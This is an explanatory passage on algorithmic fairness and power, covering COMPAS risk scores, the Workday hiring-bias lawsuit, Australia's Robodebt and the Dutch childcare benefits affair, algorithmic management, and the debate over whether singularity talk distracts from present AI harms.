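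People therefore have to choose which kind of equality matters more. A judge can use precision to decide how much to trust a flag, while a defendant who won't reoffend can use the false positive rate to see how likely the system is to flag him anyway. The consequences of a flag matter too. Chouldechova considered a court that gives every low-risk defendant the shortest permitted sentence and every high-risk defendant the longest. If the shortest sentence were no prison time and the longest were twelve months, the people in Group A who would not have reoffended would spend on average about 1.7 months longer in prison than their counterparts in Group B. If a flag brought help with housing or addiction instead, the extra flags might benefit Group A.

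The base rates may be wrong, because the records show only the reoffending that police discovered. American police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015. Suppose that 60 percent of each group reoffended, but police caught 85 percent of the reoffenders in one group and 65 percent in the other. The records would then show base rates of 51 and 39 percent, the same as in Broward County. Chouldechova proved what follows from unequal base rates, but the COMPAS data don't show whether the true rates were unequal.

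Obermeyer and colleagues cited studies from 2012 and 2018 in which face recognition systems performed worse on women and Black people. Kusner and Loftus thought a likely cause was that developers had trained the software mostly on white faces. Developers can improve accuracy for the worse-served group with better data, and Chouldechova's equation doesn't rule this out. The studies are old, so they are weak evidence of the size of the gap in current systems.

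Even a low error rate can matter when police search a large database. If facial recognition software wrongly matches one face in 100,000 for one group and one in 20,000 for another, searching a million photographs of each group produces about ten false matches for the first and about fifty for the second. An officer who treats a match as an identification rather than a lead to check could arrest somebody who only looks like the suspect.

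### Decisions that produce their own data

A lender that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. If its model wrongly rates a neighbourhood's residents as bad risks, the lender makes few loans there and so sees few of the repayments that would reveal the mistake. The opposite mistake is easier to find, because a borrower who should not have got a loan defaults on it. A lender that retrains its model on its own records will therefore correct excessive lending faster than excessive caution.

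Policing can have a similar effect, since police record more crime where they look for it. Imagine two districts with equal crime, where each patrol records ten offences a month. The police begin with six patrols in the north and four in the south, so they record 60 offences in the north and 40 in the south. If they then allocate patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the six-to-four split lasts indefinitely. If they instead send eight of the ten patrols to the district with more recorded crime, the next month they record 80 offences in the north and 20 in the south. An analyst who saw only the records would think crime was moving north.

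The strength of this feedback depends on where the data come from. Victims report many burglaries whether or not police patrol the area, so forecasts of burglary should be less distorted than forecasts of drug possession, which police mostly discover by searching people. An organisation can also break the loop by sometimes acting against the model's recommendation. A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants whom its model would refuse and see how many repay. The lender would lose money on some of these loans. A court would find a similar experiment much harder to justify, because it would have to release or detain defendants at random.

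### The case against Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and got none of them. According to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, he told the Wall Street Journal that one rejection came at about 1:30 on a weekend morning, which made him suspect that no person had read his application. The hour is weak evidence of a biased model, because a fixed rule or a scheduled email could produce the same message. Mobley sued Workday in 2023, and by mid-November 2026 the court had not decided whether the software discriminates.

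Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated intentionally but let claims of disparate impact continue. A practice has a disparate impact if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whatever its purpose. As a rough test, American regulators check whether each group's acceptance rate is at least four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. If an employer accepts 25 percent of applicants from the most successful group, it should accept at least 20 percent from every other group. In 2024 Lin also let the plaintiff, Mobley, argue that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers who used its software.

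On 22 June 2026, Lin largely rejected another attempt by Workday to narrow the case, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). One surviving claim concerns what the plaintiffs call "proxy indicators". ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* gives the example of gaps in an employment history, which illness or disability can cause. Software that marked applicants down for such gaps could disadvantage disabled people without recording who was disabled. Workday denies the allegations and says its technology considers only job qualifications and that employers make the decisions.

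More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim under a provisional order from May 2025. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger groups in claims of discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. They argued that the case was too expensive and complex for individuals to bring alone (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the existing group. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

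Workday's best argument is that its customers use the software in different ways. The case concerns three features, which compare the skills on a CV with those in an advertisement, rate how well an application fits the job, and search for suitable past applicants. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reported Workday's statement that most customers had never used the skills comparison. The company also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. If so, a ruling about one applicant might reveal little about another.

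Workday also made a statistical argument, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports from the court filings. The applicants' statements described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features make no difference, because people usually join such a case after employers have turned them down, so their statements would mostly describe rejection whether or not the features were on.

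A better test would compare older and younger applicants with similar qualifications at employers with and without the features. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the parties exchanged did not include it. Without applicants' ages, the plaintiffs will have trouble showing age discrimination statistically, and Workday will have equal trouble showing that there was none.

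Few people have brought similar cases. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reported that experts thought many applicants don't know when employers use AI to screen them. Many people could be affected. Workday says it processed almost a million applications a day in 2024, though its AI features did not assess all of them.

### Are people any fairer?

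Defenders of automated decisions point out that people discriminate too, and that software is easier to inspect and correct. There is good evidence for the first point. Psychologists have found that doctors perceive Black and white patients differently in intelligence and pain tolerance. In a recent trial that Obermeyer and colleagues cited, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor.

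Human review also did little to correct the scoring program. Doctors decided which of the high-scoring patients entered the care programme, and 19.2 percent of those who did were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the doctors had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, the figure would have been 26.9 percent.

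Chouldechova, though critical of COMPAS, pointed to a large literature in which statistical instruments tend to be more accurate than professional judgement. One such study simulated replacing judges' decisions to jail or release defendants before trial with an algorithm's predictions. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2026) quotes its results, which were up to 24.7 percent less crime with the same number of people in jail, or up to 41.9 percent fewer people in jail with no more crime. Racial disparities also fell.

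Those figures are based on the assumption that courts follow the algorithm, but judges don't all respond to it in the same way. When Kentucky introduced risk scores, white defendants benefited more than Black ones, although the two groups saw similar increases in release within any one county. The state's racial gap grew because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities. In another study that Narayanan cites, 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm when they overruled it, apparently because they had information that the algorithm lacked.

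People can audit software mainly when they have access to it. Obermeyer and colleagues could train several models on the same patients and see how each choice changed the result, a test nobody can run on a doctor. But they had the program's inputs and scores, as well as each patient's race and later outcomes. Companies usually keep such data private, and even after more than three years of litigation, the data in the Workday case lack the applicants' ages. An employer can also buy a tool that nobody outside the vendor has tested, so replacing a prejudiced manager with software makes discrimination easier to find only if the law requires access or the buyer demands it.

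### What fairness research has achieved

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, co-wrote a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning and later moved on to other subjects, partly out of disillusionment. He argues that the movement for algorithmic fairness, after just over a decade, has been "only minimally effective at preventing harms" from automated decisions. Companies and governments fixed or withdrew a few systems. Facebook changed how it delivered advertisements, Amazon scrapped a gender-biased CV screener, and British police altered a risk tool that flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods.

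He sees hiring software as an example of what went wrong. Vendors now advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent researchers test whether its product predicts job performance. Some tools score applicants on recorded video interviews or on how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. In 2021, German journalists added a bookshelf to the background of a recording, and one video tool scored it much higher than the original.

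A bias audit can miss this problem. A program that chose applicants at random would have about the same acceptance and error rates for every group, so it would pass two of the usual tests while being useless. It could still harm applicants, who would have to perform for a machine whose results meant nothing. Narayanan adds that employers mostly use these tools to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, and seldom to hire the engineers and psychologists who build them. Measuring fairness within one tool cannot reveal this difference in who has to face such tools.

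He gives several reasons why the focus on discrimination has achieved so little. Often the algorithm is added to an institution that already works badly, such as an employer that has no method of identifying good employees. People may also need a way to appeal, but organisations resist this more than adjusting a statistic because appeals reduce the savings from automation. In other cases the disagreement is political, because no equation can determine how much a delivery company should spend to offset America's history of segregation. In 2016 Amazon chose the neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery on grounds of cost, and the share of white residents who qualified was more than double the share of Black residents.

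Risk scores for defendants raise a similar problem. Even if COMPAS had made equal errors about Black and white defendants, someone could still object to jailing people for crimes they might commit later. The legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. They concluded from the answers that even short detention is so harmful that no existing risk tool can identify people whose risk justifies it. If they are right, fairer predictions would distribute unjust detention more evenly but would not end it.

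Narayanan's overall verdict is an informed participant's judgement, and it is hard to test because he can count the systems that people fixed but not those that companies never released for fear of exposure. He also admits that researchers have trouble showing whether small repairs delay deeper reform. Some repairs clearly fit the narrower approach he criticises. In a test, the health program's manufacturer removed most of the measured bias by changing what the program predicted, without any reform of American medicine.

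He says that every successful repair required public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it. But the benefit of more attention depends on what people examine. Another audit of a video-interview tool's average scores might do little for applicants, whereas a test of whether the tool predicts anything could give employers a reason to stop using it.

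## How do automated decision systems shift power?

A decision system can treat every group alike and still leave the people it judges with less power. They may have to disprove a claim that an official once had to prove, or be given no reasons for a decision. They may also have nobody to explain an unusual case to.

Automation also spreads mistakes more widely. Suppose a hundred officials each review 200 files a year and one of them misreads the law. Her mistake spoils 200 files, and somebody may notice that her colleagues decide similar cases differently. If a program contains the same misreading, it spoils all 20,000 files, and comparing them doesn't reveal the mistake because the program has treated them all the same way. The program could also pass the usual tests for bias.

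Governments in Australia and the Netherlands showed in the 2010s how much damage this can do to people on welfare.

### How Robodebt created debts

Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme popularly known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The department had long compared the earnings that people on benefits declared with those that employers reported to the tax office. Before Robodebt, it picked out about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for more precise figures.

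A 2023 overview by a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explained how Robodebt replaced this work. The software divided the total an employer had reported evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer gave, which was often a whole year. Unless the person supplied details that explained the discrepancy, the software used the average to calculate a debt. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

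In a hypothetical case with simplified benefit rules, a woman has no work for the first half of a year and earns A$2,000 a fortnight in the second half. She gets A$500 a fortnight in benefits while she has no income. She can earn up to A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefits, and then loses 50 cents of them for each further dollar she earns. She truthfully declares no earnings for thirteen fortnights and stops claiming when she starts work. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.

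| In each of her 13 fortnights on benefits | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$425 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$75 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$425 |

The software would calculate a debt of 13 × A$425, or A$5,525, although she had received exactly what she was entitled to. The department could add a 10 percent penalty, bringing the demand to A$6,077.50.

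Income averaging works only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, wrote in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours. The method was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year begin at different times.

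### Proving a negative

A person could avoid the debt by proving the average wrong, but the department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, and its own website had told people to keep their payslips for six months. Some former employers had gone out of business, and some people did not want to tell an old boss they had been on benefits.

Many people never knew they had to prove anything. The department wrote to old addresses and to online accounts that their owners no longer checked, and in its 2015 trials only about 40 percent of people made contact. Others logged on and confirmed the annual total, which was correct, but were not warned that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those subject to the online system.

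Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. Debt notices did not explain how the debt was calculated. People could appeal to a tribunal, but they had to work out what the department had done before they could say what was wrong with it.

Several tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department then corrected each case and kept using the method against everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other people with the same problem could not easily learn that someone had won.

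The scheme grew too fast for its mistakes to come to light gradually. In September 2016, after a last trial with about 1,000 people, the department began sending 20,000 letters a week. Its officers had previously reviewed that many files in a year. By that Christmas, newspapers were reporting many false debts, but the government defended the scheme for almost three more years.

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not fit the law. The 2015 Cabinet proposal didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. A law firm advised in 2018 that the method was not permissible, but officials left that advice in draft. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it was about to settle a case in the Federal Court.

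### What Robodebt cost

Robodebt raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, according to *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026). The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, and Carney puts the total it had to repay or write off at A$1.751 billion. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) calculated that Robodebt instead cost the government A$565 million, before the latest settlement.

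An earlier settlement paid about A$112 million in compensation in 2022. The claimants appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* confirms that the Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) reported that about 125,000 registered claimants would share the new settlement, or A$3,800 each on average. Repayments, cancelled debts, compensation, and legal and administrative costs brought the scheme's total cost to more than A$2.4 billion.

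TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reported the Royal Commission's finding that Robodebt had caused at least three known suicides. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found dishonesty and collusion to hide the lack of a legal basis, and it criticised the ombudsman and other watchdogs for failing to hinder the scheme. It also heard evidence that welfare fraud, which ministers had used to justify such measures, was tiny.

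The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that agencies tell people when they use automated decisions, explain the process in plain language and offer a clear way to seek review. It also recommended that agencies make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that the government consider creating a body to audit such systems. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government accepted the recommendations at least in principle, but promised only to consider the legal framework and the audit body.

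Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member who had criticised averaging while the scheme was running, thinks individuals now have adequate ways to get a wrong decision corrected. He is less satisfied with the protection against another faulty scheme, because the government could still keep its workings secret and one person's successful case might again not help the others affected.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

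The Dutch tax authorities administer an allowance that helps working parents pay for childcare. In 2013 they introduced a self-learning model, which adjusts its own scoring as it processes data, to estimate the risk that an application was incorrect. One of its inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" (DutchNews.nl, *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling*, 2021), so the authorities did not need a proxy for foreign origin. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that people without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores.

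Under an "all or nothing" rule, Dutch parents who made an error could lose their entire childcare allowance. Suppose a mother received €10,000 in a year and paid €200 too little of her own share of the childcare costs. The authorities could demand all €10,000, whereas a proportionate system might have reclaimed a few hundred euros. If they also judged that she had acted with malice or gross negligence, she could not arrange to pay in instalments. Parents lost the allowance without being told why, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020).

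Tax officials also took action against whole groups of parents. They called this the 80/20 approach and accepted the risk that it would catch law-abiding parents, who had no means of redress.

*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, concluded that the state had breached basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax authorities, but also the politicians who had passed a rigid law without a hardship clause and the courts that enforced it even more harshly than it required. Until the courts changed their approach in October 2019, even a parent who got a hearing before a sympathetic judge was unlikely to succeed.

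Dutch officials labelled at least 10,000 people as fraudsters, by an early count, and some of them lost their jobs, marriages or homes (DutchNews.nl, 2021). Some had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The authorities also took hundreds of children from their parents as a result, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024). The government resigned in January 2021, after promising each family at least €30,000.

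Many parents were still waiting for effective compensation in February 2024, when a second parliamentary inquiry found that budget cuts and digitisation had reduced access to help for people who struggled with forms. The first couple to testify at that inquiry were still trying to get their children back from foster care, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). In May 2026, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to a headline in NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

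### Was it the software or the policy?

Some writers on Robodebt think the word "algorithm" understates officials' responsibility. Graycar and Masters (2021), in *A failure of artificial intelligence*, called the bureaucratic process "malign" and argued that it was meant, directly or as a side effect, to harm and stigmatise people on welfare. The Royal Commission's findings support part of this. The Commission found dishonesty and possibly a "callous disregard" for people who could not use an online system, but attributed much of the officials' behaviour to their eagerness to deliver the savings ministers wanted.

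Robodebt's software had faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted some earnings twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. But if programmers had fixed every fault and the policy had stayed the same, the woman in the example would still have received a demand for A$5,525, because the software would have done what officials asked.

Officials could have applied the same policy without the software. In 2015 the department ran a manual version that relied on the same tax data when people did not reply. But the scheme began with 866,857 possible overpayments, and at the old rate of 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed about 43 years to review them. The rule was unlawful with or without automation, but automation made it practical to apply the rule to hundreds of thousands of people. The policy depended on the software from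 the start, because most of the expected savings required the department to do without the officers who used to check the files.

In practice the department could not do without them. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries, which is one reason the savings never appeared.

The Dutch model had a different role, affecting which families suffered, while the law and its enforcement largely determined how much. If the tax authorities had chosen applications at random, foreign parents would not have faced extra suspicion from the model, but any parent caught in a small error could still have lost the whole allowance. If the authorities had kept the model and reclaimed only overpayments, they would still have discriminated, but far fewer families would have been ruined. Amnesty International, the model's most prominent critic,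 accepts something similar in *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), a set of answers about its report, where it calls the model a small but important part of the affair.

Robodebt used only arithmetic, not machine learning. Carney considers it "a stretch" to call the scheme automated decision-making, since it mostly removed human investigation from an existing process. It fits the broader definition used here because the software largely settled whether a person owed money. But a law that applied only to AI, which Carney defines as software that generates outputs without explicit programming, would not have covered it.

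A better algorithm would have solved only part of the problem. If the department had trained a model that guessed each person's fortnightly earnings correctly 95 percent of the time, it would have issued far fewer false debts. But it would still have been demanding money based on a guess and leaving people to disprove it with payslips they no longer had.

Robodebt's simplicity helped its opponents. Anyone who understood averaging could quickly find a counterexample, and lawyers could point to the section of the law it contradicted. Stopping the scheme still took more than three years and a court case. Carney asks what would have happened if a similar scheme had been legal, or had used a sophisticated machine-learning model. He doubts that the safeguards of the time would have ended either one without a change of government.

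### When the boss is an app

Workers can lose power in similar ways through algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor and evaluate their work. It is most visible on ride-hailing and delivery platforms and in large warehouses.

A delivery app might offer a courier €5 for a job and give her fifteen seconds to accept. She doesn't know what it offered other couriers, or whether refusing will mean fewer offers later. The company knows both, and it can learn from thousands of refusals how little it needs to pay. If a customer complains that the food never came, the app might suspend her account until she shows that she delivered it. She is then in much the same position as someone with a Robodebt letter, except that she can try to work for a rival platform, while a person on benefits has only one welfare department.

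A warehouse scanner can record the seconds between one item and the next. If a pallet were blocking the aisle, a supervisor on the floor would see why a worker was slow, but a program that has only the scan times would just record the worker as slow. To correct the record, the worker would have to know about it and find someone able to change it.

The same records can protect workers. They can prove how many hours somebody worked, and a fixed rule for allocating shifts stops a manager from giving the best ones to friends. How much this helps workers depends on whether they can see and challenge the data, and on how easily they can leave the job. Employers usually choose the software, so they have little reason to let workers see or challenge the data unless a law or a union makes them.

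### Power over the technology itself

Power can also concentrate in the companies that build advanced AI. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) argue that this follows from the leading companies' goal of building machines that match and then surpass general human abilities and work without human help. Progress toward that goal looks most impressive when a company puts as many resources as possible into the machine and involves as few people as possible. A small group of engineers therefore gains control over large amounts of capital.

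Their most striking example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They write that Microsoft, which employed some of them, invested $1 billion in its development through OpenAI in a single year, when OpenAI had about 150 employees. That is nearly $7 million per employee. They find roughly the same ratio of investment to staff at the Soviet state planning agency in 1975. The comparison shows how few people were involved, but it is weaker evidence of their power over others, because Soviet planners set targets for a whole economy, while others could choose whether to use OpenAI's product in 2020.

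Siddarth and colleagues also worry about workers' bargaining power. Technology can displace workers by taking over their tasks, or reinstate them by creating new tasks for people. In the United States, these effects roughly balanced from 1947 to 1987, but displacement then outpaced reinstatement and workers' share of national income fell. The researchers cite an estimate that automation explains 50 to 70 percent of the rise in wage inequality. They acknowledge that most of that automation came from robots and older software, so the estimate is evidence of what replacing workers can do but doesn't measure the effects of modern AI.

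One objection is that capitalism is to blame, since companies would use the same algorithms for better ends if those ends were profitable. Siddarth and colleagues reply that companies often optimise poor measures of profit. A social network may maximise clicks because they are easy to count, although clicks correlate poorly with whether customers are satisfied or will come back. This is a fair point against blaming profit alone, but managers chose bad targets long before AI, so it doesn't show that the pursuit of human-level machines is the cause. A company with the vision they reject can also produce the kind of technology they want. DeepMind, which they criticise, built AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and they praise it as a tool that complements medical scientists.

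The strongest reply to worries about concentrated power is that AI capability becomes cheaper and spreads. Some developers publish their models' trained weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run and adapt the models. If software efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated, a model that costs $90 million to train today would cost about $10 million in two years. A university or a small country might then be able to build a model that only a giant company can afford today.

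Cheap models leave the leading companies with little control over their customers when two-year-old capability is good enough, as it may be for translating documents. But a two-year delay could be decisive where power depends on being ahead, as in finding flaws in a rival's software. Companies that own data centres can also charge everyone else to run the models, and open models do not include the private data that large platforms have collected.

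Open models also do little to help a person harmed by an automated decision. They let more landlords, employers and agencies score people, and an applicant may be no better able to challenge a free model than an expensive one. The Australian government needed neither a leading model nor much computing power to run Robodebt. It had access to people's tax records and could deduct the debts it claimed from their benefits and tax refunds.

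## What exactly do critics say the singularity distracts from, and how?

Torben Swoboda and colleagues have tested in formal terms the argument that talk of the singularity is a distraction, but most people who make the argument do so in short essays. These critics disagree about whether a singularity is possible, which present problems people neglect, and what causes the neglect.

### From a blind spot to a political charge

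Crawford and Calo (2016) made an early version of the argument in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, a comment in *Nature*. They complained that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. They quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who wrote that people fear computers will get too smart and take over, when the real problem is that "they’re too stupid and they’ve already taken over the world". Hospitals and courts had adopted AI systems, but there was no agreed method for measuring their lasting effects on people.

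Crawford and Calo described three usual ways of dealing with AI's social effects: following rules and best practice after deployment, consulting future users about their values during design, and using thought experiments. They considered all three valuable but insufficient. A thought experiment about whom a driverless car should hit does not help a city decide whether to spend money on buses instead of driverless cars, or how safe the car must be before it goes on the road. They thought the prospect of a superintelligent machine ruling over people framed the moral questions just as narrowly.

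They proposed what they called social-systems analysis, which would examine a system's effects on everyone involved, from its conception to its regulation, and would draw on law, sociology and anthropology as well as computer science. One example was a model that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It usually worked well, but although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, it advised doctors to send patients with asthma home. The hospital automatically sent those patients to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records as needing further care, and the model treated them as low-risk. An engineer who tested the model against the same records could easily miss the mistake, but anyone who asked how the hospital treated patients with asthma would have a good chance of finding it.

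In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared the singularity to an urban legend, with just enough scientific plausibility to support a thrilling punch line. He thought such alarms distracted people from the control they were giving up, one sensible step at a time, to machines that cannot think. A driver follows a navigation system because it knows the roads better. A doctor who overrules a diagnostic program with a better record than any human risks a malpractice suit. He warned that people then trust machines with tasks the machines can't handle, and lose the skills they would need if the machines failed. Dennett repeated the warning in his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*. Unlike Crawford and Calo, who wanted researchers to study harm that was already happening, Dennett mostly wanted people to worry about a different future.

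The argument reached a much wider public in 2023. That May, hundreds of business leaders and academics signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war (Los Angeles Times, *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology*, 2023). A month later, a *Nature* editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", concluded that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk were not constructive.

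Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, called it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once, and thought the editors had ignored the cost of being wrong. An emergency room tests many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending home one person with a failing heart is much worse than a wasted test. By the same reasoning, the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They suggested the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. They said no adequate scientific discussion had yet shown that the risk could be ruled out. This is a good objection to dismissing the subject, but it doesn't establish how much space an editor should give it.

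Later texts were more openly political. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023), the researcher Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender contrasted AI's "imagined potential to wipe out humanity" with wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, housing discrimination, and wage theft by management software. O'Sullivan went further in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*. He described talk of superintelligence as an "apparatus of power" that turns questions about company conduct into philosophical puzzles, and wrote that this was "neither accidental nor benign". His much longer list of neglected problems includes the trauma of content moderators, the electricity used in training, the spread of synthetic text, and the effect of social media on young people's mental health.

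Another round followed in September 2026, when a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and posted that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that this estimate was "not unreasonable". Essays in the British magazine Prospect, the American newsletter The Contrarian and the South African technology site ITWeb objected to how much attention such warnings received.

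### Impossible or overrated?

Some of these critics think the singularity is not a real threat. Hanna and Bender called powerful machines going rogue a "fantasy". In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, the philosopher Floridi called singularity scenarios fanciful and "at best distracting and at worst irresponsible". He argues that AI acts successfully without being intelligent, so its progress does not lead towards a singularity.

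Others think only that people give the singularity too much weight. Dennett accepted that the singularity was possible in principle. The columnist at ITWeb doubted that anyone had defined intelligence well enough to speak of superintelligence, but agreed that future risks "deserve investigation". In an extract from her 2023 book *Unmasking AI*, included in AIPressRoom's *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini wrote that she did not oppose preventing the creation of fatal AI systems. She suggested that governments worried about lethal AI could start by banning autonomous weapons, which can kill people without being superintelligent.

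Dennett also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, as did David Chalmers and the ethicist Peter Singer. He could have signed it without changing his mind, because the statement doesn't mention superintelligence, and a disaster could also begin with people trusting incompetent machines too much.

New evidence affects the two groups of critics differently. Hanna and Bender wrote in 2023 that large language models have no understanding of text and cannot reason, and compared them to the Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy. Those claims are hard to reconcile with models that by 2026 could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, or with METR's finding that AI had helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic. If their case depended on the models being useless, it would now be much weaker. Critics who say only that the singularity gets too much weight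 can accept this evidence, but they then have to say how much weight would be right, and the essays rarely do. If a regulator assigned 60 of its 100 staff to future catastrophes, a critic who considers a catastrophe impossible would reassign all 60, while one who considers it overrated might reassign only 30.

### Is there a fixed supply of attention?

The simplest claim is that people can think and talk about only so much. Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter wrote in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* that a focus on imagined long-term risks "does a disservice" to the people and planet the technology affects today. O'Sullivan writes that every moment spent debating how to control a machine that doesn't exist is "a moment not spent addressing algorithmic harms".

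To show that the singularity distracts from algorithmic harms, a critic needs to show that people would otherwise have spent the time on those harms, since time spent on any other subject is also time not spent on them. This is hard to show because the same figures can support either side. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories a month about AI, of which 10 concern extinction and 30 concern present harms. After a dramatic warning it runs 150, of which 45 concern extinction and 36 concern present harms. The share of stories about present harms has fallen from 30 to 24 percent, so a critic can say that extinction crowded them out. But their number has risen by a fifth, so an opponent can say that the warning brought them more readers. Which of them is right depends on whether readers spend a fixed amount of time on AI or whether interest in one kind of risk leads them to the other.

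The claim of distraction would gain support if coverage of present harms fell below its earlier trend, or if people who had just read about extinction were less concerned about biased software than people who had not. Researchers can test the second possibility with a survey experiment that randomly assigns what each person reads.

### Do money and talent follow the drama?

Buolamwini wrote that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources" and legislative attention. O'Sullivan explains how this might happen through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. If they judge that a small chance of catastrophe outweighs continuing harm, they put preventing the catastrophe first. For example, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a thousand would save eight million lives on average,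 not counting people not yet born, which is more than any reform of welfare software could be expected to save. This comparison depends entirely on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which nobody can measure.

According to O'Sullivan, donors who accept this reasoning have put significant sums into AI safety research, and young researchers see "where the money and prestige lie" and plan their careers accordingly. The Contrarian adds that effective altruist think tanks, among which it counts Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have received many millions from Silicon Valley.

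These facts, if correct, show where money went but not where it came from. An effective altruist who stopped buying mosquito nets to fund AI safety would have taken money from malaria prevention, not from auditors of hiring software. The claim would be much stronger if a foundation cut its grants for studying discrimination to pay for work on superintelligence, or if applicants for doctorates in AI safety said they would otherwise have studied welfare systems. Grant records and a survey of applicants could show whether either is the case.

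O'Sullivan also combines two kinds of spending. He cites Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI as an effect of superintelligence narratives, but investors hope to earn that money back from products. They are attracted more by the promise of powerful AI than by the danger, and the money would probably not have gone to civil rights groups if everyone had stopped predicting doom. The investment could still draw engineers away from other kinds of AI, as he says. Siddarth and colleagues made a similar complaint about companies that pursue human-level machines. Crawford and Calo made a more modest request that governments, foundations and companies invest more in studying AI's social effects, which people can support without accepting the displacement claim.

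### Who is responsible when a machine misbehaves?

Critics also argue that describing an AI system as an independent being may make people forget the company that built it. The computer scientist Lanier made an early version of this argument in *The Myth Of AI*, using the example of translators whose work supplies the text behind translation software. People say the translators are helping the AI, but he argued that they are enriching whoever runs the computers. He compared this to telling labourers that a pyramid serves a god when it serves an elite.

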